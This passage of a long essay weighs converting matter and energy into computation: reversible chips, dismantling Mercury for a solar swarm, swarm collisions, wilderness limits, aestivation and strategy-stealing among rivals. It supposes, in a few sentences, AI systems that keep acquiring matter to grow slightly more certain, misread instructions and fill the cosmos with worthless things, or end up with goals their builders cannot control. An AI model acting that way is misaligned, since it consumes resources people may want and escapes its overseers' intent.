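The technology is still at an early stage. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips, many of which worked as expected and none of which became a commercial product. He mainly blames the inductors that store the recycled energy, and proposes superconducting ones. A single layer of these should be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a high-end AI chip would need hundreds of layers. In August 2025 the London company Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which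 used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving closes very little of the million-fold gap. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but this is a company's hope for its own product.

Other researchers have got much closer to the limit by using extreme cold. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that switches with an estimated five times the minimum energy, but it works at −269°C (4 K) and its refrigerator uses much of the energy saved. Even a perfect refrigerator needs so much energy to move heat from 4 K to a room at 300 K that erasing a bit takes at least as much energy in total as Landauer's limit at 300 K. Cold computers have an advantage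 only where they can release their heat into cold surroundings, as in deep space.

Reversible computing makes the most efficient hardware less general. Thornton considers adiabatic circuits unlikely to suit a general-purpose processor and recommends them for highly repetitive calculations. Reversible computing also makes extra matter more useful, so an owner who wants as much computation as possible would have more reason to convert everything. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that an owner can save energy by running more reversible chips, each more slowly. If the energy per operation is proportional to speed, then *N* chips running at speed *v* do operations at a rate proportional to *Nv* and use power proportional to *Nv*². With a fixed power supply, total computation is proportional to √*N*. Doubling the number of chips adds 41 percent, compared with about 20 percent for doubling the mass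 of Wright's large spheres.

### Converting only a small share

An AI acting for undecided people needs only enough computation to help them find out what they want. A small share of the available matter might provide that, with the rest left unconverted. This answers most of the objections to turning matter into computing substrate, because people who want a wilderness or a different kind of computer would still have nearly all the matter they started with.

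The amount of matter needed could be very small. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to run a million brains for a year. Even if computers needed a thousand times as much energy as brains for the same thinking, a tonne of hydrogen would power as much thought. Wright's formula also gives a reason to start small, since the sphere at 0.1 au uses a hundredth of the matter of the one at 1 au but does more than a quarter as much computation.

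How large the share should be depends on what the next tonne of computers would add to the quality of the decision, compared with the chance that somebody will want that tonne raw. Suppose that converting everything would improve the eventual decision by an amount worth 10 percent of all the owner's matter, and that the improvement is proportional to computation. Computation grows roughly as the fourth root of mass in Wright's large spheres, so converting a share *s* gains 0.1 × *s*^(1/4). If the converted matter will be worthless with probability *q*, the expected loss is *qs*. The best share is then

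s = (0.1/4q)^(4/3).

If *q* is 50 percent, the owner should convert about 2 percent of the matter. If *q* is only 5 percent, the best share rises to about 40 percent. If *q* stays at 50 percent but the improvement is worth 40 percent of the owner's matter instead of 10 percent, the best share is about 12 percent. These inputs are invented and probably make the share too large, because doubling the computer's power is unlikely to double the quality of its advice.

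The share should also be smaller if more computing wouldn't speed up the thinking much. People need time to talk to each other and try out different ways of living, and a larger computer won't shorten that time much. If the owner can build more computers quickly, they can start with very few and add more when a question turns out to be hard. If building takes decades, they may need to start with more. It is also better to convert a dead asteroid first than a forest, though someone may one day want the asteroid left alone.

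The share may not stay small by itself. An AI told to find out what people want as accurately as possible could always become slightly more certain by building more computers, much as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. To stop it, its designers would have to make it treat using up raw matter as a loss, just as the quasi-option tax charges a planner for each hectare of the valley.

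## Taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors

Computers need energy, however little matter they contain, and the largest supply within reach is the Sun. It gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly all of which escapes into deep space. Catching most of it would take collectors with a far larger area than the surface of any planet, and therefore a great deal of material. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to get that material by taking Mercury apart.

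Armstrong and Sandberg studied how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. The six hours in their title refers to their estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. They use *exploratory engineering*, which means working out what known physics allows, and don't predict that anyone will do this. They assume that machines can take over any task that people can do.

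### Thirty-one years of exponential growth

The collectors would be separate satellites orbiting at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Armstrong and Sandberg spread half of Mercury's mass over that area:

0.5 × 3.30 × 10²³ kg / 4.21 × 10²² m² = 3.92 kg per square metre.

That is enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The sheets would act as mirrors and focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. The other half of the planet would provide material for these engines and cells or go to waste.

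Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines use the power to mine material and launch it, factories in space turn it into collectors, and the collectors beam power back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight hitting the collectors reaches Mercury as useful energy. A tenth of this energy is used to launch material, at about 9 million joules per kilogram, and the rest is used to break chemical bonds and reprocess material, or is wasted. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors.

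Taking Mercury apart goes fast because the launched material becomes new collectors, which power further launches. In a rough calculation, a square metre of collector catches about 9,000 watts and delivers 3,000, of which 300 go to launching. In five years, that launches about 5,300 kilograms, half of which becomes some 670 square metres of new collector. If we treat each five-year cycle as a single step, six cycles multiply the original area by about 9 × 10¹⁶, more than the factor of 4 × 10¹⁶ needed to cover the whole sphere. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, disassembling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

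The result doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions. If each square metre of collector supplied enough energy to build only 67 more, the job would take about nine cycles, or 46 years.

### What the matter could still become

| Stage | What the owner could still do with the matter | What this stage destroys for good |
|---|---|---|
| Intact planet | Anything, including leaving it alone | Nothing |
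| Surface mined away | Almost anything that needs rock or metal | The craters and lava plains |
| Loose material in space | The same, with much less launching to do | The rest of the geological record |
| Finished collectors | Collect energy, or melt them down | The energy spent on refining |
| Dust blown out of the Solar System | Nothing | The matter itself |

The order of these losses matters to an owner who might stop halfway. Most of Mercury's mass is still in place after 27 years, but its surface is removed early. Removing 1 percent of the mass evenly would strip off at least 8 kilometres of rock, destroying the craters an owner might want to study while leaving nearly all the metal.

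When the last of Mercury is mined, most of its matter will have left the surface within the previous four years. Processing takes five years, so this matter will still be loose rock and half-refined metal. It will already be in space, and it could become habitats, ships or computers as easily as mirrors. For an owner whose goals all need building material, mining Mercury therefore adds options, as the road into the valley did.

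The collectors are specialised, but making them narrows those choices only slightly. Iron foil is easy to melt, and the energy it collects could run computing substrate or almost anything else.

### The problem of heat

The fast schedule has a serious engineering problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay on an engineering blog, points out that much of the energy sent to Mercury will turn into heat there, and that the planet can lose this heat only by radiating it from its surface. A surface of area *A* and temperature *T* radiates

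P = σAT⁴,

where σ is a constant. To radiate the Sun's entire output, Mercury would have to reach 97,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs far less power than that, about 0.04 percent of the Sun's output on average over the last four years. But if all the energy not used for launching became heat on the surface, even this would raise the temperature to about 13,000 K. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K.

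The table gives the shortest time in which the builders could supply enough energy to take Mercury apart without exceeding a given temperature. It uses the essay's generous assumption that each joule of lifting produces only one joule of heat.

| Highest surface temperature | What happens at about that temperature | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | The launch machinery melts, whatever its material | 53 years |
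| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt | 850 years |
| 1,000 K | The ground stays solid | 14,000 years |

These times are too short because they ignore the shrinking of Mercury's surface as the planet is taken apart. Accounting for this adds about two-thirds to each time. If each joule of lifting also produced nine joules of heat, the times could be another nine times as long.

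The essay considers several ways around the problem. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior wouldn't work, because the Sun's full output would melt all of Mercury within hours. A better idea is to throw material a few hundred metres up for a large passing satellite to catch, which would transfer much of the heat to the satellite. The most promising suggestion is to use less of the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. A complete sphere of such film would contain about 0.1 percent of Mercury's mass, so the builders would have to launch about 0.2 percent if half the material was unsuitable. At 1,000 K, launching that much would take about 45 years instead of 14,000. Struts and heat engines would add to the mass, perhaps multiplying it several times.

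Heat is therefore a strong objection to dismantling the whole planet in 31 years, but a weak one to building a complete swarm. The thin design is also much better for an undecided owner, because it could collect just as much light while leaving more than 99 percent of Mercury unused. The film could not be much thinner, though, because below about a gram per square metre the pressure of sunlight would overcome the Sun's gravity and push the collectors away.

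### Putting the planet back

An owner who regretted taking Mercury apart would not lack the energy to reassemble it. The planet's *gravitational binding energy*, which is the energy needed to pull all its matter apart against its own gravity, is roughly

U = 3GM²/5R = 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules.

*M* is Mercury's mass, *R* its radius and *G* the gravitational constant. The Sun gives off this much energy in about 79 minutes.

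Reassembly would release the binding energy as the pieces fell together. Averaged over the planet, that is about 5 million joules per kilogram, enough to melt the new Mercury if it happened quickly. Reassembly would need energy mainly to bring the collectors together, because a complete swarm needs orbits tilted at every angle. Collectors at Mercury's distance travel at 48 kilometres per second, and tilting an orbit by 60 degrees takes an equal change in velocity. Doing this for every collector would take about six days of the Sun's output, even with perfect engines. That is about a hundred times the binding energy, but still a small amount for the owner of a complete swarm.

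The result would be a ball of iron and rock with Mercury's mass but without the record of its history. Some of Mercury's craters are about four billion years old and preserve evidence of what was hitting the inner planets at the time. An owner could scan the planet before dismantling it, but not completely. The densest memory that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, holds 5 × 10²² bits per gram. Recording one bit for each of Mercury's atoms would take a diamond with about a third of the planet's mass. A coarser record, with one bit for each cubic millimetre, would fit in little more than a tonne of diamond.

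Economists have argued about whether people can recover even the material. In the 1970s Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a founder of ecological economics, held that matter becomes unavailable through use, much as energy does. Tyres shed rubber onto roads and coins lose copper as people handle them, and he thought nobody could ever collect all of it. He proposed this as a fourth law of thermodynamics, under which complete recycling is impossible.

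Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, replied that the second law of thermodynamics sets no such limit. A society can recycle everything if it has an outside source of useful energy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material. The physics supports Ayres. The least work needed to extract one mole of a substance from a dilute mixture is *RT* ln(1/*x*), where *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *x* is the substance's share of the mixture. For iron at one part in a billion and room temperature, this is about 0.9 million joules per kilogram, less than a twentieth of the energy the steel industry uses to make a kilogram of steel. Real machines would need vastly more energy because they would have to process a billion atoms to find each atom of iron, but the second law does not rule this out.

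Romeiro and Sá Earp (2012) defend Georgescu-Roegen in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth*. They argue that every round of production and recycling must lose some matter and energy to the environment, because production would otherwise be a perpetual-motion machine. This argument doesn't answer Ayres, since a system that runs on sunlight isn't a perpetual-motion machine.

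Ayres's stockpile still limits how much matter can be in use. Suppose a tenth of the material in use wears out each year and becomes scattered waste, and machines can recover only a thousandth of the waste each year. The two flows balance when there is a hundred times as much waste as material in use. At these rates, an owner recycling forever could keep only about 1 percent of the matter in use at any time.

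Ayres's reply also requires the scattered matter to stay within reach. On Earth gravity ensures this, but near the Sun fine dust can escape.

### A swarm that somebody has to steer

*Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) examines what would happen to a swarm of collectors that nobody maintained. Once steering failed, collectors would begin to hit each other at tens of kilometres per second, and the fragments from each crash would destroy more collectors. Engineers already worry about this kind of *collisional cascade* among satellites around the Earth.

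For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, Lacki finds a collision time of about 0.16 years. This means that each collector would have one collision in about two months if the swarm around it stayed the same. But the swarm would fill with debris, and the cascade would destroy most of the original collectors in about 0.0063 years, or a little over two days. Lacki's simulations fit the formula

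cascade time = collision time / (1 + *v*^(5/3)/80).

Here *v* is the typical collision speed divided by about 0.32 kilometres per second, the speed at which Lacki expects collectors to break up. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, orbits are shorter and speeds are higher, so the same formula gives a collision time of about two weeks and a cascade time of about six hours.

Lacki also gives a much longer cascade time of 41,000 years, but for a sparse swarm of about 340 planet-sized sheets meant to attract distant astronomers' attention. The swarm would have a collision time of a million years and catch less than a millionth of the star's light.

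The short times assume that the collectors' orbits are random. Lacki expects builders who want a swarm to last to arrange it in circular belts, each tilted slightly more than the one inside it, so that neighbours move at nearly the same velocity. Even then, Jupiter's gravity would disturb the orbits enough to destroy a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years. A very dense swarm may need more belts than can fit without crossing, in which case its collectors would have to steer around each other from the start, and the swarm could fail soon after the steering did.

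The loss after a cascade would be permanent. Sunlight pushes grains of rock smaller than about 0.4 micrometres in radius out of the Solar System in roughly the time of one orbit, and larger fragments would keep grinding each other down to that size. Even if machines could recover scattered matter on Earth, they could not recover Mercury's iron from interstellar space. Georgescu-Roegen's conclusion is right in this case, though not for the reason he gave.

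Maintenance could prevent this. Lacki calculates that collectors might correct their orbits without fuel by tilting to reflect sunlight, and suggests that self-replicating robots could turn wreckage into new collectors. Some dust would still escape, so the robots would occasionally have to mine more material.

Building a complete swarm therefore commits its owner to maintaining it. An owner who abandons the swarm eventually loses the matter in it too, whereas one who abandons a dam or a factory loses only the structure. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that maintenance will fail for long enough to start a cascade, the chance of losing the swarm over 10,000 years is 63 percent. People who wanted a very long time to decide on their goals would need either extremely reliable machines or a way to dismantle the swarm safely.

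Dismantling Mercury may also lead to the removal of other planets. Lacki notes that planets disturb the swarm, so its owners would have a reason to remove them. Taking the Earth apart would require a few days of the Sun's energy output, and ejecting Jupiter from the Solar System would require decades of it. Lacki worries that a civilisation spreading through the galaxy might destroy every planet to protect its swarms, then lose the swarms anyway and leave nowhere for life to begin again.

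A smaller swarm is much safer. The collision time is inversely proportional to the share of the sphere the collectors cover, so a swarm that caught 1 percent of the light would take about a hundred times as long to fail. It could also leave wide gaps between its belts.

### Sunlight on Earth

Mercury orbits closer to the Sun than the Earth does, so a complete swarm of collectors there would block all direct sunlight to the Earth. The Earth would not necessarily freeze, because the collectors would eventually give off most of the energy they catch as heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth might receive nearly as much power as it does now, but as infrared radiation, which plants can't use. Most of the darkening would happen in the last few years of construction, leaving people little time to object.

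To let sunlight reach the Earth, each collector could turn edge-on when it passed between the Sun and the Earth. A permanent gap in the swarm would not work, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, sunlight bound for the Earth passes through a circle about 860,000 kilometres across. By letting that light through, the owner would lose about one part in 70,000 of the swarm's energy.

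The builders could also replace the missing sunlight. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes a system of lasers that could light the Earth after the Sun became too bright. The Earth receives only 173,000 terawatts, less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, so even a very inefficient replacement would use almost none of the swarm's power. Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would cast no shadow on the Earth, but they would need nearly seven times the area and would radiate heat back towards it.

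According to *Making Habitable Worlds* (Narasimha, Safonova and Sivaram, 2023), a complete sphere would also trap the solar wind, the stream of particles that helps shield the Earth from cosmic rays. The wind forms a bubble that now keeps out more than 75 percent of the cosmic rays arriving from the rest of the galaxy. Briefly turning the collectors edge-on would do little to preserve this bubble.

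Letting sunlight reach the Earth would take so few resources that an AI with even a slight preference for doing so would probably do it. But the protection would last only as long as the collectors were steered. If half-millimetre collectors broke up into micrometre-sized dust, the dust could block the Sun completely until sunlight blew it away.

### Limits on how much to convert

Few goals need all of the Sun's light. Harry estimates that about 0.7 percent of Mercury's mass would be enough to capture 1 percent of it, even using foil half a millimetre thick. That would supply some 22 million times as much power as the Earth receives. Harry proposes using this power to remove gas from the Sun, which would slow the Sun's ageing and keep the Earth in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. People who want to preserve the Earth for that long may therefore need to convert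 part of another planet.

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose that people use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose one-eighth because an exponentially growing economy that has used that share of its resources needs only three more doublings to use them all. At 3.5 percent annual growth, each doubling takes about 20 years, so a society that reached the limit would have about 60 years to change course.

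Self-replicating machines would leave much less time. If the area of the collectors grows several hundredfold every five years, three doublings take about two years or less. The machines would also launch much of each batch of material before the previous one was in use. A limit of one-eighth could still work for these machines, but their designers would have to build it in from the start, because people could not count on noticing the limit and then negotiating.

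The limit also depends on what people measure. Narasimha and colleagues estimate that the Solar System contains about 1.8 × 10²⁶ kilograms of rocky material, including the cores of the giant planets. An eighth of that is nearly 70 times the mass of Mercury and about twice the combined mass of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, so a limit based on mass alone would allow people to use up all four planets. Elvis and Milligan say they don't mean to reserve seven-eighths of every object, but they accept that any plausible scheme will also restrict what people do in particular places.

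Other writers would protect whole worlds. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist tradition that holds that people have obligations to each planet or moon, and that takes the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty as models. On this view, making even the thin-film swarm from Mercury's material would wrong the planet. The builders could use asteroids instead. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but still several times what the film requires. Mining asteroids would spare Mercury but destroy part of another record of the early Solar System.

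Moving a planet is less drastic than taking it apart. Narasimha and colleagues calculate that lasers could push Mars into a warmer orbit over a few thousand years, using about 10³² joules, or three days of the Sun's output. An owner could later push it back with a similar amount of energy. Warming would melt the ice caps and change the surface, but the rock underneath would mostly survive.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose dividing the cosmos by location rather than by a fixed share. They would preserve the Earth and its surroundings for humans and other life, and convert the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. They present this as a compromise in which each side gives up very little, because the Earth is a tiny part of the cosmos and people have hardly used anything outside the Solar System. It is also a hedge, because the Earth would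 remain if an AI misunderstood its instructions and filled the rest of the cosmos with something worthless.

This kind of hedge protects people against a bad result but does not leave them free to choose. If they later decided that distant galaxies should stay as they are, preserving the Earth would not help. Baum and Owe doubt that the whole cosmos is worth preserving, and they leave it to others to argue for postponing the decision. They do allow for learning during the expansion, since an AI that found a better way to convert matter could go back and redo the regions it had already converted. But those regions might by then contain minds with a claim to continue existing, so people would face the same choice they now face about the Earth. Baum and Owe suggest leaving such regions alone and using the better method only further out.

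Baum and Owe also consider separate reserves around other places worth keeping, and sectors in which different groups could pursue different values. Sectors would suit people who know what they want and disagree, but larger reserves would be better for people who are still undecided. Baum and Owe point out that even a reserve the size of the Milky Way would leave almost all of the accessible cosmos for conversion, and that a reserve covering just the Solar System would spare Mercury.

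## Storing energy unspent

Rather than setting aside only a reserve, people could leave nearly all matter and free energy unused until they decide what they want, since unburned hydrogen can still power almost anything. Whether this is safe depends on what happens to the unused energy in the meantime.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that energy becomes enormously more valuable if its owner waits to use it. To explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, they suggest that advanced civilisations may be *aestivating*, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Such a civilisation would gather resources early and then stay inactive until the universe was colder.

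Stored energy can support more computation later because Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature. In deep space, the relevant temperature is that of the cosmic background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now 2.7 K. This radiation cools as the expansion of space stretches it. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), distances between separate groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Each doubling halves the temperature, so one joule can then erase twice as many bits. Even reversible computers would benefit, since they still need to erase bits to correct errors.

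The cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, because the accelerating expansion itself produces very faint radiation. A joule can then power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today. By Sandberg and colleagues' calculation, the mass-energy of the Earth alone could then support more computation than the whole observable universe could now. The minimum temperature also gives the civilisation a reason to stop waiting, since it would otherwise always gain by waiting a little longer.

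The practical gain would be much smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects limit error correction more than heat does, so a civilisation might start computing at that temperature, after roughly 270 billion years. Each joule would then support about 270 million times as much computation as it does now. The civilisation would also have to compute very slowly to avoid warming itself. At 10⁻³⁰ K, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to cool after erasing a single bit.

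To explain the missing aliens, the hypothesis assumes that some civilisations matured long before ours, spread over large volumes, solved their internal coordination problems and can defend what they hold. It also assumes that at least some of them choose to wait, and that a waiting civilisation is nearly invisible. For people deciding whether to store energy, only the assumptions about coordination and defence matter, but they must also care mainly about computation. If they could turn energy into something valuable without computing, the temperature would not matter in the same way.

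The store also has to be extremely safe. A gain that doubles every 12 billion years grows by only about one part in 17 billion a year. If the yearly chance of losing the store stayed above that, its owner would do better on average to start using the energy at once. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system can have some chance of lasting forever if it slowly keeps adding backup copies. If the full multiplier were real, even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the wait would leave an average gain of 10²⁴.

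### Why waiting gains less than that

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the multiplier depends on a hidden assumption about where a computer puts its entropy. (Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the original argument fairly.)

They start from the fact that erasing a bit requires somewhere else to put its entropy. Any system that has not reached equilibrium has room for more entropy. This room is its *negentropy*, the difference between its present entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky.

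The original argument assumes that an energy store can do a great deal of work but absorb almost no entropy. Under that assumption, all the entropy has to go into the background radiation, so waiting for the radiation to cool is worthwhile. But the present universe is full of objects at different temperatures. A civilisation could run an ideal heat engine between a hot object and a cold one until their temperatures were equal, using the work to erase bits and putting the entropy into the cold object.

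Suppose there are two blocks, one at 400 K and one at 100 K, and that each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. They end up at 250 K. Their total entropy rises by

1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 446 joules per kelvin,

which is enough room for about 5 × 10²⁵ erased bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in this calculation.

The two blocks still contain all their energy, so the owner can use it again when the sky is colder. For a block with heat capacity *C* and temperature *T*ᵣ under a sky at temperature *T*, Bennett and colleagues find that the owner can erase

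N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (Tᵣ/T − 1 − ln(Tᵣ/T))

bits. When *T* is very small, this is nearly proportional to 1/*T*, so waiting does pay at this second stage. But using the difference between the blocks now costs nothing later. If we apply the formula to both blocks, an owner who evens them out today and waits to use the rest erases exactly as many bits in total as one who leaves them alone until the sky is cold.

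Even after all its matter had reached one temperature, a civilisation could continue without waiting. It could enclose some of the background radiation in a large container and use it as a cold object. It could later reverse the heat transfer because it would still control the radiation. It would have to release entropy into the open sky only after it controlled all accessible matter and had used up every temperature difference. Bennett and colleagues conclude that only then would it have a reason to wait.

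This reply is convincing about the universe as it is now, but it does not show that waiting never helps. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model treats the background radiation as an infinite heat bath. If the radiation a civilisation can reach is effectively finite, both sides' conclusions might fail. Ord still presents waiting as the way to get the most computation from each galaxy, and mentions the reply in a footnote without settling the dispute. He also doubts that anyone could build hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures, and treats the gain as an upper bound.

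Bennett and colleagues consider a civilisation that already knows what to compute. People who are undecided have a separate reason to wait, because negentropy spent on one program is not available for another, and they may waste it if they spend it before choosing a goal. In the terms used for the valley, the reply removes most of the pure postponement value but none of the quasi-option value. Undecided people would therefore have a reason to wait while they are still learning what they want, perhaps for centuries, but not for a trillion years.

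### What disappears in the meantime

Some stores of energy run down even when left alone. Bostrom writes in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that suns are "illuminating and heating empty rooms". Our Sun turns more than four million tonnes of its mass into light every second. It has about 5 billion years of steady hydrogen burning left, so waiting a century loses roughly one part in 50 million of the remaining output.

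How much the loss of starlight matters depends on later technology. Over their whole lives, stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass. Ord notes that dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7 percent of its mass as light, so the lost starlight would matter little to an owner who could do that. It would matter much more to an owner limited to fusion. Some building material is also lost permanently, because about 2.5 percent of the mass that goes into forming stars ends up in black holes, from which people might recover energy but not matter.

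The expansion of the universe causes a different kind of loss. Light leaving the Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. Light that leaves next year will reach about one light year less far, measured on today's map of the galaxies, because space is expanding faster and faster. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by

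3 × 1 / 16.5 billion,

or about one part in 5 billion. The sphere contains some 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them pass out of reach each year.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 or so in our Local Group |

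The first row follows from the annual rate, and the others are Ord's. They assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it does not, people might lose far fewer galaxies, or none.

### The cost of a century

Bostrom estimates how many potential lives such delays would prevent. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human brain took 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. A century's delay would therefore lose about 10³⁸ lifetimes, or 10²⁹ for each second of delay. With biological humans instead of simulated ones, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

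Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of permanent failure matters more than haste. The resources will last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, agrees that the relative loss is what matters. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the quality of what people eventually do by one part in 5 billion.

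Developing faster spacecraft could also justify a long delay. Waiting 100 million years for craft that travel at nearly the speed of light would put 2 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, while relying on craft limited to a tenth of the speed of light would put about 99.9 percent out of reach.

Paul Christiano similarly thinks that people's decisions now may speed up or delay settlement by decades, but that astronomical events take far longer. On Ord's figures, a 50-year delay would lose about one reachable galaxy in 100 million. In the twelve-bit example, burning early was better than waiting only if more than two-thirds of the bits would decay first. Physical decay is therefore a very weak reason for undecided people to convert anything this century.

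What happens to people during the delay matters much more than the galaxies lost. If an extra century of waiting added one percentage point to the risk of extinction, the expected loss would be about 500,000 times the loss from those galaxies. As with the polluted lake, doing nothing can be the irreversible choice, although the danger here comes mainly from human affairs.

Delay also favors some goals over others. Bostrom's calculation counts future lives equally, whenever they happen. But someone who mainly wants people alive today to benefit could lose nearly everything from a century's delay, because most of those people would die first. Bostrom accepts that this view gives more weight to speed. An AI that stored everything for later would be siding against this view, so it should probably spend a small share of its resources on keeping living people healthy while they decide.

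### Which kinds of storage are nearly neutral

Slowing waste is close to neutral when no possible goal needs what is being wasted. In *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere*, Page (2022) considers an extreme way to do it, which is to surround the Sun with a perfect mirror. The reflected light would add energy to the Sun. Adding energy to a body held together by its own gravity can make it expand and cool, so fusion would slow down. With the mirror at twice the Sun's present radius, the hydrogen would last about 1.3 trillion years, and at three times the radius, it would last 59 trillion. A small hole could let out as much energy as people needed.

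Page sets practical problems aside, and no real mirror is perfect. In earlier calculations that he cites, partly reflecting shells generally dimmed stars by less than half. A good mirror around a star with no life around it, and which nobody wants to look at, would help almost any later goal that needs fuel, but a mirror around our Sun would freeze the Earth unless the builders replaced the light.

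Some methods of preventing waste use up too much of what they save. Sandberg and colleagues consider wrapping a galaxy in a graphene balloon to stop gas escaping. The balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns and save only about ten times that mass in gas. To find enough carbon, the builders might have to mine 400 million Suns' worth of stars or gas clouds.

Gathering matter that would otherwise pass out of reach is also fairly neutral, although it takes a lot of resources. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) proposes surrounding distant stars with collectors and using the stars' own light to propel them towards home. Reflecting a star's light in one direction would give too little thrust, so the engines would also have to expel some of the star's mass. Very large stars would burn out on the way, and very small ones would accelerate too slowly to overcome the expansion of the universe.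 With perfect engines and a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could collect suitable stars from up to about 210 million light years away. In 30 billion years it would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would have had without collecting them.

Sandberg and colleagues also estimate that moving matter from as far away as possible would leave only 7.7 percent of the reachable mass, though that would still be about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster. An owner who needs material would be better off with that much than with none. But a galaxy that passes out of our reach still exists, and anyone living there could go on using it. Gathering its stars would take them from any inhabitants, and from people who wanted distant galaxies left as they are.

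An AI could instead send small probes to distant galaxies and have them wait for instructions. This would leave the stars alone, but the instructions would have to leave Earth before each galaxy passed out of reach. If that happened in 50 years, people would have only that long to decide, and after that the probe would have to act on its own judgement.

Removing fuel from a star stores it very well, but is a much less neutral way to save energy. Small stars burn slowly. By Hooper's approximate formulas, dividing the Sun's mass into five equal stars would cut its total light to about 3 percent and let each star burn for some 560 billion years. Taking the Sun apart would take about as much energy as it now emits in 55 million years, far less than the division would save for later use. But it would freeze the planets and kill whatever lived on them, and putting the gas back would not restore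 that life.

A lifeless star may still matter to people who want to see it shining. Bennett and colleagues hope that a powerful civilisation would keep a few stars and supernovae as "a grand public art project". People can see only about 9,000 stars with the naked eye, out of at least 100 billion in the Milky Way, so sparing every visible star would give up less than one in ten million. That would not satisfy someone who wanted the whole galaxy left shining. An AI that doesn't know whether its users will want the whole galaxy preserved should leave the fuel where it is for now, because waiting a century loses so little.

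Stored energy may also need guarding. Sandberg and colleagues expect an aestivating civilisation to leave machines behind to protect its territory, and suggest that these might stop younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes. The energy would remain available to its owners for any goal they later chose, but not to anyone else.

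## Rivals who convert first

An owner can guard stored energy against thieves, but a rival can still overtake the owner by using its own resources. Most of the owners described so far had no rivals. If several parties gather resources at once and some already know what they want, the parties that keep their options open may hold a shrinking share of the total.

Strategy-stealing is supposed to prevent this, because people can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence and decide later how to use the results. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail. In a reply, the researcher Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them into three groups. In the first, influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others. In the second, the total at stake is not fixed, so one side can gain by threatening to destroy part of it. In the third,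 people want things other than influence over the distant future.

### What a settled goal is worth in a race

A settled goal does not by itself make its holder grow faster. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would fall behind if it made them early, because paperclips don't produce anything. It would do better to build mines, power stations and computers first, and so would people who had not decided what they wanted.

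It might come from how easy the goal is to specify and check. If people can build very capable AIs but can't control which goals those AIs end up with, building one is a good plan only for someone who happens to like those goals. Christiano considers this the most important way for the assumption to fail. Institutions may have a similar problem, since it can be easier to run one on short-term measures of success than on what its members care about.

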